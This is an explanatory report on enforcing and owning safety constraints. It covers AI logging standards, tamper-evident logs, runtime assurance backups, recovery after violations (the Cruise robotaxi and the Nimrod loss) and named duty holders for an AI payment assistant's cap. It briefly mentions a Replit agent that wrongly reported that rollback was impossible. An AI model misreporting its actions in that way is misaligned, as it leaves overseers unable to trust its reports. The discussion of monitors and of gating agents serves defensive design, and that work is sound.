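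A general standard for AI logs is close to completion. ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. The companion matters because, as Smith explains, European standards supply the mapping to the Act that lets developers who follow them presume compliance. The German standards body DIN, in its project entry *Artificial intelligence*, now gives the international text a 2026 date but still lists the European version as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* put publication of the European version in June 2027, less than six months before the first of the new deadlines.

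Even a detailed system log may omit what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. For example, an entry reading "approved by the finance manager" doesn't show whether the manager saw the whole email or only a summary, or how long the manager spent on it.

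### Privacy, storage and control of the evidence

Keeping more detail makes a log more useful but also more dangerous. To audit the data rule properly, the company has to keep the emails that the judge examined, including the blocked ones. The log then becomes a second collection of the personal data that the rule protects. EU data-protection law still applies to personal data that organisations process under the AI Act, and it requires them to hold no more than they need. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges the conflict and suggests redaction, encryption and restricted access, but it doesn't establish which of these would leave a log good enough for an audit.

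The conflict is mild for the cap. An auditor has to know that two payments went to the same recipient, but not who the recipient is. The log can replace each name with a fixed code, and the company can keep the list that links codes to names separately, with tighter access. But if "Northgate Supplies" and "Northgate Supplies Ltd" are one supplier with two codes, an auditor who sees only the codes can't tell.

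The data rule is harder, partly because a hash chain makes deletion awkward. If an email's text is part of entry 2, deleting the text breaks every later link. One solution is to store the text elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The company can then delete the email when its retention period ends without breaking the chain. But if the email says something guessable, such as a salary, somebody could try every likely figure until the fingerprint matched. The company can prevent this by adding a random string to the text before computing the fingerprint, and deleting the string along with the text.

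After the text is deleted, an auditor can still confirm that the judge examined and passed an email, but can't check whether the judge was right. Compliance with the data rule can therefore be checked only while the text is kept. If complaints about disclosed data usually arrive within three months, keeping the text for six months is defensible, but keeping it for ten years "just in case" probably isn't.

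Storage is a smaller problem for software agents, though not for a fleet of cars recording video. If a decision record takes 2 kilobytes, 100,000 actions produce 200 megabytes. Keeping everything the model read before each action, perhaps 500 kilobytes per action, produces 50 gigabytes, which is still cheap to store. The reason to keep the assistant's full context for less time than its decision records is privacy rather than cost.

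Deciding who should hold the log is harder. The holder is usually the organisation that the log might embarrass. If the finance manager answers for the cap and also administers the log, they have both the strongest motive to change £400 to £200 and the best access to do it. If an outside vendor runs the assistant and keeps the logs, the company may have no evidence of its own. The AI Act's retention duties cover only logs under an organisation's control, so even the deployer of a high-risk system might have little to keep. The company should therefore secure access to the logs in its contract with the vendor.

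The EU's AI Office can order an operator of a system it supervises to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance, under powers the EU added in July 2026. But such an order can't restore log entries that someone has already deleted or that the system never wrote.

A small company can arrange useful checks on its log without a regulator. Each night, the gate could send its latest fingerprint and the day's number of entries to the company's outside accountant, who already receives the bank statements. The accountant learns nothing about anybody's emails from a fingerprint, but in a dispute can check that nobody has altered or shortened the log since that night, and can compare the payments it records with the bank statements.

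## What should happen after a constraint is violated?

Suppose the accountant's comparison on Monday confirms that Northgate received £1,100 on Friday, £100 more than the cap allows. The company then has five things to do:

- Contain the violation. It suspends the gate's access to the bank account, so that the fault can't let any more money out.
- Reach a safe state. The assistant may still prepare payments, but the finance manager makes them by hand.
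- Repair the harm or compensate for it. If Northgate's invoices were genuine, there may be nothing to recover. If one was fraudulent, the company asks the bank to get the money back.
- Find the cause. Perhaps the gate was using an old list of recipients, on which Northgate's new account belonged to a different supplier.
- Decide whether and when the assistant may make payments again.

The order of these steps matters. If the finance manager investigates before suspending access, the gate can fail in the same way during the investigation. If somebody updates the list of recipients without first copying it, they destroy the best evidence of the cause.

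### Stopping is not always safe

A safe state is one in which the hazard is under control. The company can reach a safe state almost immediately by suspending payments, because holding the money for a day or two harms nobody. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can control its hazards by stopping, and fail-operational if it has to keep some function going after a fault, as an aircraft in flight does.

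Some systems fall between the two because they can stop doing their main job but must still keep themselves working. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a satellite that loses contact with the ground during an eclipse. If something fails, it can enter a safe mode in which it turns its solar panels to the sun and points its antenna at the ground to receive commands.

Whether stopping is safe for a car depends on where it stops. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated Cruise's robotaxis both for braking too hard and for becoming immobilised, and said that either can increase the risk of a crash. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, add that a car that stops to protect itself can block an ambulance or a fire engine. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody definitively showed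 that any of them injured a person, but delaying a fire engine endangers people who have nothing to do with the car. A designer therefore has to ask whether a stopped car is safe for everyone nearby as well as its passengers.

### Switching to a trusted backup

When a system has to keep going, something else must take control. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In aviation it is known as runtime assurance, and the standards body ASTM describes it for aircraft in its standard F3269. It has four parts:

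- an untrusted controller, which does the normal work and may be too complex for anyone to verify, such as a neural network
- a trusted backup, which performs less well but is simple enough to verify
- a monitor, which tracks the state of the system
- a switching rule, which determines when the backup takes over

This design is attractive for a safety case because the argument depends on the backup, the monitor and the switch instead of the untrusted controller. Above all, it depends on switching early enough.

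Let S be the set of safe states, and let R be the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system inside S from then on. Some states are safe but not recoverable. For example, a car five metres from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything, but braking can't prevent a crash. A rule that switches to the backup at the edge of S is therefore too late, and the rule has to switch early enough to keep the system inside R.

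Let T be the time until the monitor's next check plus the time the backup needs to take effect. If the system is now in state x, the untrusted controller may continue only if

every state it could reach from x within time T lies in R

If the check passes, the system will still be recoverable when the backup takes effect, even if the next check triggers the switch to it. The same reasoning applies at each later check, so a system that passes its first check never becomes unrecoverable.

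A braking example shows what this requires. A delivery vehicle drives towards a wall at v = 10 m/s. Its backup brakes at b = 5 m/s², the untrusted controller could accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s², and T is half a second. The vehicle needs a distance of at least

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b = 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 metres

The first two terms are the distance the vehicle covers before the brakes take effect, by which time it may be travelling at 11 m/s. The last term is the braking distance from that speed. A designer who considered only the braking distance from 10 m/s would set the switch at 10 metres. In the worst case, the vehicle would then have 4.75 metres left when the brakes took effect and would hit the wall at about 8.6 m/s.

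On a wet road that halves the braking force, the required distance grows to about 29 metres. The backup therefore has its own operating domain, and a monitor designed for a dry road can switch to it too late even when every component works. Larger margins protect against this, but they make the backup take over in many situations that the untrusted controller would have handled well.

The gate on the assistant's payments is an easy case, because its backup action, paying nothing, is always available and takes effect at once.

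### Alarms that leave no time to recover

In industrial plants, engineers often choose an alarm threshold and write a recovery procedure without checking whether the procedure can still succeed when the alarm sounds. In *RISK*, Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026) searched for cases in which the procedure can no longer succeed by then. They assumed an attacker who can change settings remotely, but only within permitted limits, and who loses access as soon as the system detects the attack.

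In one case, a water tank overflows at level 100 and has an alarm at 90. An attacker increases the inflow and reduces the drainage shortly before the alarm. Because the controllers check the level only at intervals, it has reached 96 by the time recovery begins. The operator correctly closes the inlet valve, but this takes about three seconds. The level rises by 1.5 a second during that time and passes 100 before the valve has closed. Recovery had to begin by the time the level reached 95.5 (100 − 3 × 1.5) to prevent the overflow.

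Abbas and colleagues classify the state at the moment of detection by what happens when somebody carries out the existing procedure:

- Recovery is feasible if the procedure reaches its intended end state in the time allowed, without breaking the constraint it is meant to restore or another constraint.
- It is infeasible if the procedure runs out of time or the original constraint breaks first, as with the tank.
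- It is unsafe if the recovery action itself causes a different violation. In a simulated chemical plant, operators cool an overheating reactor by venting gas to a scrubber, which neutralises it. If the scrubber is already close to its limit, continuing to vent may release toxic gas.

Their tool reads a plant's control programs, alarm rules and recovery procedures, and a language model proposes attacks that use up the margin for recovery. Each proposed attack runs on a software copy of the controllers, and the researchers then confirmed the results on three testbeds with real controllers. Detection came too late in 392 of 517 scenarios, with recovery infeasible in 222 and unsafe in 170. Adding one advanced attack detector preserved recovery in only 28% of those 392 scenarios, and adding a different one preserved it in only 20%.

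The tool searched for failures to recover, so its 76% rate does not estimate how often they happen in real plants. Two existing attack generators that don't target recovery produced such failures in only 7% and 8% of scenarios. The label "infeasible" also covers cases that end in an emergency shutdown, which may be expensive but safe. The testbeds had no separate safety shutdown system to catch these cases.

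The researchers then changed the plants' settings, adding earlier alarms, limits on how fast equipment could change and more gradual recovery actions. Failures fell from 392 to 111. This is good evidence that timing was a large part of the problem, but they replayed the old attacks instead of searching for new ones. An attacker who knew the new settings could probably cause more failures.

They also analysed the steam boiler of a working fertiliser plant, using 12 days of its data in a simulation. They found that an attacker could lower the water level so quickly that the boiler shut down even though the alarm and recovery procedure worked as designed. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem. They moved the triggers for intervention earlier and added checks that the valves respond, which also helps when the cause is a worn valve rather than an attacker.

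### Leaving the operating domain

A system can also become unsafe by leaving its operating domain, even if nothing has failed. Besides missing the boundary or recognising it too late, Hawkins and colleagues list four ways in which an autonomous system can end up outside while still in control:

- The conditions change without warning, such as when a flash flood covers a road.
- The boundary is ambiguous or has moved.
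- The system recognises the boundary but has nobody to hand control to, or the handover fails.
- It takes too long to leave autonomous mode.

Their transition model tracks whether the system is inside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously, which gives four states. The developer examines each possible move between them:

| Move | Assessment |
|---|---|
| An autonomous system leaves its domain | Higher risk, and should be brief |
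| It returns to its domain while still autonomous | Should be safe, but the developer must verify any manoeuvre it uses to get back |
| It gives up control inside the domain or while leaving it | Should be safe if the handover succeeds in time |
| It gives up control after it has already left | Should be safe |
| It resumes autonomy inside the domain | Normal |
| It starts autonomous operation outside the domain | Should never happen |

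The fourth row is too optimistic, because giving up control outside the domain is safe only if somebody is ready to take it, and conditions there are often the hardest for a person to take over in.

The developer has to define and justify a minimum risk strategy for the time the system spends outside its operating limits. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car in extreme weather cannot change the weather and needs another way to limit the danger. A drone blown out to sea should not carry out its usual emergency landing. Where no handover is possible, continuing autonomously may be the safest choice, even though nobody has shown it to be safe in those conditions.

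Many strategies rely on a person, and Hawkins and colleagues give reasons for caution. Drivers can take around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's sideways position after taking over from automation. At 30 m/s, the car covers just over a kilometre in that time. The driver is steering throughout, but stabilising the car takes far longer than the second or two needed to grab the wheel. People who only watch a system also tend to miss the moment when they should intervene, and they lose skill because they seldom practise. They may even take over from a system that is behaving safely because they don't understand what it is doing. If it is unclear who has control, the person and the system may each leave an action to the other.

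An autonomous ship that navigates itself only where the channel is wide enough may hand control to its crew and take it back repeatedly along one route. Choosing a wider route could be safer than improving each handover.

### A recovery manoeuvre that added harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman uses two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel, stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, and began to move again about a twentieth of a second later.

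This second movement was a recovery manoeuvre. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software made the car pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the robotaxi had also failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

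The robotaxi stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Its software still hadn't recognised that a woman was under it, although a camera showed her legs throughout. The car stopped because her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a fallback mode. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The car industry calls the intended result of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level. The robotaxi had already reached a much safer state when it first stopped. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it.

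Remote staff connected to the robotaxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. Waiting briefly for their approval would probably have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic could have encouraged a design that moved off so quickly. That criticism was reasonable in general, but a car that has just hit an unidentified object has much stronger reasons to stay where it is.

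The human part of the recovery also went badly. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Cruise first classified the crash as minor, based on information from its remote staff. The company had a response plan but did not follow it, because staff considered it too laborious.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company then told the authorities, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before its meetings with officials on 3 October. Cruise intended to show the full video and let the officials draw their own conclusions. But in three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit on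 24 October.

Koopman warns that both investigation reports may present Cruise as favourably as possible, because the company commissioned them to regain trust. That makes their admissions about the manoeuvre more credible, but it is also a reason to treat their account of Cruise's intentions with care.

### Undoing what a software agent has done

A software agent has no momentum, so stopping it is usually easier than stopping a car. Dealing with what it has already done is harder. Some of its actions can be undone more fully than others.

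Some violations can be rolled back by restoring an earlier state. If the assistant overwrites the supplier list, the company can restore last night's copy. This requires a copy that the assistant cannot alter and a restore procedure that somebody has tried. The company also shouldn't rely on the assistant to say whether rollback is possible, since the Replit agent wrongly said it wasn't.

Rollback can also cause damage. Restoring last night's list removes today's legitimate changes, and it doesn't reverse payments the assistant has already made using the wrong list, because those are outside the company's system. Reversing their effect takes a new action, which engineers call a compensating action, such as a refund request or a deduction from the next invoice. This can fail, for example if a fraudster refuses to return the money. A supplier might also refund the company twice if the assistant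 receives no answer to its request and sends it again, so each request needs a unique reference that lets the recipient ignore a repeat.

Other actions are irreversible. Once a stranger reads an email containing somebody's home address, the company can warn the person affected and ask the stranger to delete the message, but it cannot make the stranger forget the address. Irreversible actions therefore need the strongest checks beforehand, because no later step can make up for a missing check.

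Even a full refund does not erase a violation of the cap, so the log should contain both the payment and the refund. Gopinath similarly argues that changing a system's rules cannot erase an earlier violation.

### Reviews need a deadline

Some actions are doubtful enough to need a person's decision but not clearly wrong enough to block. SARC refuses such an action if nobody answers in time. Besanson requires every rule that sends an action to a person to state the action's reversibility window, the period within which somebody can undo it without further cost. The review has to finish within that window. In Besanson's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager's decision. If the manager changes the order, the gate checks the new version before letting it through.

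In that example, the order hasn't gone out yet, so there is nothing to undo, and the deadline mainly prevents requests from waiting forever. The reversibility window matters more if the company pays first and reviews afterwards, because refusal then means recalling the payment.

Suppose the company's bank can recall a payment within 30 minutes of sending it. This is a generous assumption, since many instant transfers allow no recall. The assistant makes a slightly unusual payment at 10:00 and puts it in a review queue. If a recall takes two minutes to process, the reviewer has to decide by 10:28. If no approval has arrived by then, the gate must start the recall automatically.

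Whether the reviewer can meet this deadline depends on the queue. Besanson models requests as arriving at random, with review times that vary around an average. For one reviewer who can complete μ reviews an hour and receives λ requests an hour, the average wait before a review starts is

(λ/μ) / (μ − λ) hours

If reviews take five minutes on average, μ is 12. With six requests an hour, the average wait is five minutes. With ten, it is 25 minutes, which is still inside the 30-minute window. But some requests wait longer than average, and the review itself takes time. In this model, the chance that a request takes longer than t hours from arrival to decision is e^(−(μ − λ)t). The chance that it takes longer than 28 minutes is about 6% with six requests an hour and 39% with ten.

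So at ten requests an hour, the gate would recall nearly four in ten of these payments without anyone deciding on them. Removing expired requests from the queue would help somewhat. A second reviewer would help much more, cutting the average wait to about a minute and the share of late decisions to under 1%. The company could also send fewer payments for review, or hold the doubtful ones instead of releasing them. Overnight, when there is no reviewer, every payment in the queue would miss its deadline, so the gate should release payments for later review only while a reviewer is on duty.

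Besanson chooses to refuse unanswered requests by default because automatic approval would bypass review when the queue is busiest. An attacker could then get a bad payment through by flooding the queue.

### When refusing is itself unsafe

Refusal is a safe default only if doing nothing keeps the hazard under control. A braking computer cannot safely do nothing, and the assistant has milder versions of the same problem. If it delays the company's insurance payment past midnight, the company may be uninsured the next day. If its judge blocks an email warning staff of a gas leak because the email includes a home address, the delay could do far more harm than disclosing the address.

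A list of prohibitions doesn't reveal these cases, because a system that refuses everything satisfies it. Gopinath therefore wants a specification to also state what the system must still be able to do. For the assistant, the company could list the payments that must not lapse and give each a default. An unanswered request about the insurance premium might go to a second person an hour before the deadline. If that person doesn't answer either, the gate could pay the expected amount to the insurer's known account, within the cap. The company would have approved this narrow exception in advance, when it had time to think about it.

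### Deciding when to restart

Cruise's recall shows what a decision to return to service can involve. The company traced the dragging to its collision detection software, then spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It wrote an update that it said would have kept the robotaxi where it was. It installed the update first on test cars supervised by a person on board, and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before returning those cars to the road.

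The sequence was sound but started late. Cruise kept its driverless cars running during most of the review and did not pause the whole fleet until 26 October, two days after California's suspension. Koopman argues that the company should have stopped them immediately after such a serious injury. The recall also covered only the software that chose the wrong manoeuvre. It did not address why the robotaxi lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, or why it didn't wait for remote staff.

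Good restart criteria would ask for more than a fix for the immediate fault. For the assistant's payments, the company could require that:

- it has found out why the gate let the payment through, and the logged events support that explanation
- it has searched the rest of the log for the same fault, including days when the fault did no harm
- the corrected gate blocks Friday's second payment in a replay, along with variations such as a third account in Northgate's name
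- the gate still allows the payments that it should allow
- somebody has settled every payment that was waiting or unconfirmed when the assistant stopped
- the gate, the monitor and the log all use the same version of the rule and the recipient list
- payments resume in stages, with a stated condition for stopping again

Several of these follow from the conditions Gopinath sets for changing a system's model or policy while it has unfinished work. The new version must be able to continue from the existing state, keep the required capabilities, honour earlier commitments and come with matching checks. Unfinished payments are easy to overlook. If the assistant restarts with an empty queue, it may treat an unconfirmed payment as one it never made and pay the supplier again.

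The company should write these criteria before it needs them, because during an outage, when suppliers are asking for their money and the finance manager is making payments by hand, even a weak explanation of the fault can seem good enough. For the first week after restarting, the assistant might make only payments under £200 to established suppliers, and the company would suspend it again if the bank's list and the gate's log differed even once.

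## Who owns a safety constraint, and what does ownership require?

If the bank's list and the gate's log differ in the week after the restart, somebody has to suspend the assistant again, even if suppliers are waiting for their money. People usually call this person the constraint's owner, but the word can refer to any of five roles:

- the author, who writes the constraint and settles what it means, such as whether two accounts count as one recipient
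- the operator of the monitor, who keeps the gate, the alarms and the log working
- the person who may stop the system
- the person who accepts the remaining risk, such as the chance that one supplier receives £2,000 around midnight
- whoever answers in law if the constraint fails

A small company could give all five roles to its finance manager, but some of them combine better than others. The person who accepts a risk should also be able to stop the system, because otherwise they can only agree to whatever happens. Someone else should operate the monitor, because the log may show that the owner made a mistake. The company cannot freely choose who is legally responsible. Under data-protection law, for example, the company itself is responsible for the personal data it handles, even if an internal document names the finance manager.

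Jaradat and Punnekkat write in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime* that the organisation building a safety case should be accountable for owning the risks. This is correct but incomplete, because a particular person has to notice an alarm and decide to act on it. The loss of an RAF aircraft in 2006 shows what can happen when several organisations share a safety case and nobody in particular owns it.

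### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, fire broke out on Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft flying over Afghanistan, soon after it had refuelled in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He described the crew's last minutes in a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013). They received the first warnings within 90 seconds of refuelling, and the aircraft exploded six minutes after that. The crew could not reach the part of the fuselage where the fire was, and it had no automatic extinguisher. Nothing they did could have controlled the fire, so somebody had to deal with the hazard before the flight.

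The aircraft's safety case should have led somebody to do so. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

The Review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how a known hazard passed through BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the project team. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably caught fire on a duct carrying hot air. The safety case listed this duct as hazard H73, but BAE Systems left it "Open" and "Unclassified". BAE Systems left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and deliberately didn't disclose these numbers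 at the handover meetings in 2004. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision, didn't read the reports carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable".

Each organisation had some reason to feel reassured by the other two. BAE Systems had a customer who would check its work, the customer had hired the people who built the aircraft, and both had an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave also describes a "dilution" of responsibility within the ministry, whose organisation, rules and safety processes were so complex that it was hard to tell who was accountable for what. He separately criticises its many safety committees and working parties. Many of those involved also assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They did not change their minds when a hot-air duct ruptured on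 another Nimrod in November 2004, during work on the safety case.

Pressure to cut costs made matters worse. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, and *The Nimrod Review* describes a shift in priorities from airworthiness to financial targets. Haddon-Cave quotes a former senior officer who said that careers had once depended on mastering airworthiness, but by 2004 depended on controlling the budget.

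The Review concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This is easier to accept for the duct than for the refuelling system. The duct was already on the list and only needed a proper assessment. The evidence that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling emerged only after the accident.

### The duty-holder system

In April 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), an independent regulator, and then introduced a system of named duty holders. The MAA's *RA 1020* makes each duty holder legally accountable for keeping risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The head of each service is automatically a duty holder and appoints the others by name at two lower levels: senior officers who own the safety case for each type of aircraft, and commanders, usually in charge of an air station.

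The regulation covers six things that an owner needs. The company could provide simpler versions for the cap:

| Requirement | Duty holder in UK military aviation | Owner of the assistant's cap |
|---|---|---|
| A name | Is appointed by name and formally accepts the role | The finance manager, with a named deputy |
| Authority to stop | Should cease routine flying if the risk is not demonstrably tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable | Can suspend the gate's bank access without asking anyone |
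| Budget | Can ask for money to reduce risks, and sees proposals that might affect safety | Can pay for a second reviewer or a repair to the gate |
| Information | Reviews the safety case and its evidence at least once a year | Receives the alarms and the accountant's comparison directly |
| Competence | Needs experience of supervising flying, specialist training and the regulator's endorsement | Understands the recipient list and has practised a suspension |
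| A consequence | Is personally accountable in law | Answers to the directors if the cap fails |

The budget is the weak point for a duty holder, who can ask for money but may not get it. The regulation makes refusals visible by having the duty holder formally record any serious objection, which stays on the record for as long as the objection stands. If somebody overrules it during the budget process, a named person of at least two-star rank should own that decision. An overruled duty holder does not have to accept the risk and can still stop routine flying. A senior official who wants to cut maintenance therefore has to consider that the aircraft may be grounded.

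Military commanders sometimes need to break a safety limit deliberately. Under the regulation, a duty holder who agrees to extend the limit owns the risk. If the duty holder doesn't agree, a commander who goes ahead anyway accepts the risk and has to justify the decision. Any excursion beyond the limit should be as short as possible, and the regulation gives 72 hours as the longest reasonable period in all but the most exceptional circumstances.

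The company could use the same arrangement when a sales director wants to pay a supplier £3,000 tonight. Either the finance manager approves an exception and owns it, or a more senior director overrules the finance manager in writing and owns the exception instead.

Ownership also has to continue when staff change. Whenever responsibility for a safety case passes to someone new, the regulation requires a review of the whole case, including areas such as training and equipment. This makes a new owner less likely to inherit reports that nobody has read, as happened with the Nimrod.

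The ministry still uses committees, but it has tied them more closely to individuals. Under the MOD's *SMP02. Safety Committee*, the chair should be the competent person who holds formally delegated responsibility for safety, with a letter setting out its scope. The committee can make safety decisions only if certain people attend, including that person, the design organisation and the safety case report's author. This rule could not have made anyone read the Nimrod reports, but it would have brought the person who had to accept H73 together with the people who had left it open.

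The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* found in 2012 that the duty-holder system was in place. Duty holders said they had received and understood their letters of authority, and engineers could take concerns to the regulator without going through the chain of command. But the boundary between duty holders and the organisations that support them still needed clarifying, and the regulator had never been fully staffed. The audit is good evidence that the ministry built the system, but it cannot show that the system has prevented accidents, which would be hard to establish because losses like XV230 are rare.

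### Accountable executives and authorised companies

Civil aviation deals with the budget problem by choosing an owner who already controls the money. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, requires airlines and other providers to name a single accountable executive for their safety management system. US rules require this person to have final authority over the operations and to control the money and staff those operations need. This person is often the chief executive.

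The drawback of a senior owner is distance from the work. A chief executive can pay for a repair immediately, but may learn about the fault only if several layers of managers pass the news on. A military station commander is much closer to the aircraft, but has to ask for the money. Neither arrangement is clearly better. An organisation that chooses a senior owner should probably work harder to get information to that person, and one that chooses an owner close to the work should probably give that person more budget and authority.

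The two systems overlap where contractors fly military aircraft. The CAA's *Civil Aircraft Airworthiness Information and Procedures* explains that these contractors each assign an accountable manager from within the company. Unlike in the military system, one person is legally accountable for risk to life in the operations and cannot transfer that accountability.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company the main owner of the safety constraint. Before a vehicle can legally drive itself, the government has to authorise it, and an "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer, has to take responsibility for how it drives. The entity must be of good repute, have enough money and be able to carry out its duties competently. If the vehicle falls short, the government can fine the entity or suspend the authorisation. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold safety information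 from the authorities or give them false safety information, and a nominated individual in the company can be liable too. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it takes effect only when ministers bring it into force. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of commercial self-driving services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the authorisation scheme does not apply yet, so nobody knows how well it will work.

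### Owners who have no control

A named owner can also be a convenient person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers.

The operator in the 2018 Uber crash is a partial example. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to three years' probation, while prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. She had a duty to watch the road and some ability to carry it out, but she was looking at her phone. However, she neither made nor could have changed the decisions to suppress the braking for a second and to give her no warning when that second began.

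A company can help avoid this result by testing a named owner against the six requirements before anything goes wrong. If the finance manager cannot suspend payments or doesn't see the alarms, the company has named someone to blame and still has no owner. The duty-holder rules also offer some protection, because a recorded objection shows who wanted to reduce the risk and who refused.

Haddon-Cave's answer is a "just culture", which lies between blaming people for everything and blaming them for nothing. People must answer for what they did or failed to do, and the organisation must learn from it. His Review follows this approach. It names ten people for significant criticism, including two former heads of defence logistics whose organisation had been under pressure to make cuts. It also traces the organisational causes over several years and describes the underlying problems as "structure,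 culture, and procedure, not indifference". If the Review had blamed only the junior person who managed the safety case, it would have been a good example of Elish's point.

These protections still depend on whether people can use them. RA 1020 says that the ordinary chain of command will not try to influence duty holders' decisions about air safety. But an officer who grounds a fleet may worry about being passed over for promotion, and no regulation can prevent that worry. One way to check whether duty holders can use the protections would be to count how often they object or halt flying, and track what happens to their careers afterwards.

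### People who bear the risk but do not accept it

Even a well-chosen owner often accepts a risk that falls on somebody else. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where the engineers judge whether the risk is acceptable but the passengers and other road users bear it. The Nimrod's crew also bore a risk that others had judged acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to document and communicate their basis for accepting a risk, which lets people see the decision but gives them no say in it.

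The assistant's rules differ in who bears the loss when they fail. If the cap fails, the company loses its own money, so the finance manager accepts that risk on the company's behalf. If the data rule fails, an employee's home address may reach a stranger. The finance manager might reasonably prefer a judge that raises few false alarms, but the employees would probably prefer one that misses fewer violations.

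It is rarely practical to get consent from everyone affected, such as every pedestrian a self-driving car passes. A public body can instead set the acceptable level of risk for them, although people may not agree on what it should be. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission consultation that offered three standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. Parliament still had to choose, and the Automated Vehicles Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. Ministers must consult groups representing road users when they write those principles.

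For the data rule, the company could let staff representatives comment on the judge's threshold before it goes live. The finance manager would still decide, but would know what the people at risk thought of the threshold.

### A payment that passes through two agents

Ownership becomes harder to trace when software agents delegate work to each other. One safeguard is Besanson's rule, described earlier, that an action carries only the authority common to everyone in its chain. If p₀ is the person who started the task and p₁ to pₖ are the agents that passed it on, the authority at the end is

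authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ)

The symbol ∩ means "only what both allow".

Suppose the finance manager asks the assistant to settle the month's invoices, and the assistant passes each payment to a separate payment agent that also works for other departments:

| In the chain | May pay | Largest single payment |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Any approved supplier, and staff | £10,000 |
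| Assistant | Any approved supplier | £1,000 |
| Payment agent | Northgate and Birch | £2,500 |
| Common to all three | Northgate and Birch | £1,000 |

If the assistant requests £1,500 for Northgate, the system must refuse, although the finance manager and the payment agent could each pay that amount on their own authority. A request for £800 is within the common authority, but the gate must still check the cap, and it blocks the payment if Northgate has already received £400 that day.

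The rule fails if the last tool in the chain checks only the credentials of the agent that calls it. The bank would see a valid request from the payment agent, which is allowed to pay up to £2,500, and would send the £1,500. Besanson requires tools to act on the authority of the whole chain. A bank cannot do this, so the company's own gate must hold the credentials and check the chain before it contacts the bank.

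Besanson also specifies what to record about each action. For an £800 payment that goes through, the entry would hold:

- the call chain: finance manager, assistant, payment agent
- the planner, which chose the action: the assistant
- the executor, which called the tool: the payment agent
- the tool: bank transfer
- the authority in force: Northgate or Birch, up to £1,000
- the constraints evaluated, with their results: the cap, passed

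These entries form a tree, with each agent's actions attached to the request that caused them. If the assistant replaced the payment agent's entries with "invoices settled", an auditor could no longer tell who had done what, even if the log was signed.

Some payments need more than one person's approval. By default, Besanson requires everyone relevant to agree, for example both the finance manager and the workshop manager who ordered the parts. The company can let any one of several people approve a payment, but it must say so in advance and define who qualifies.

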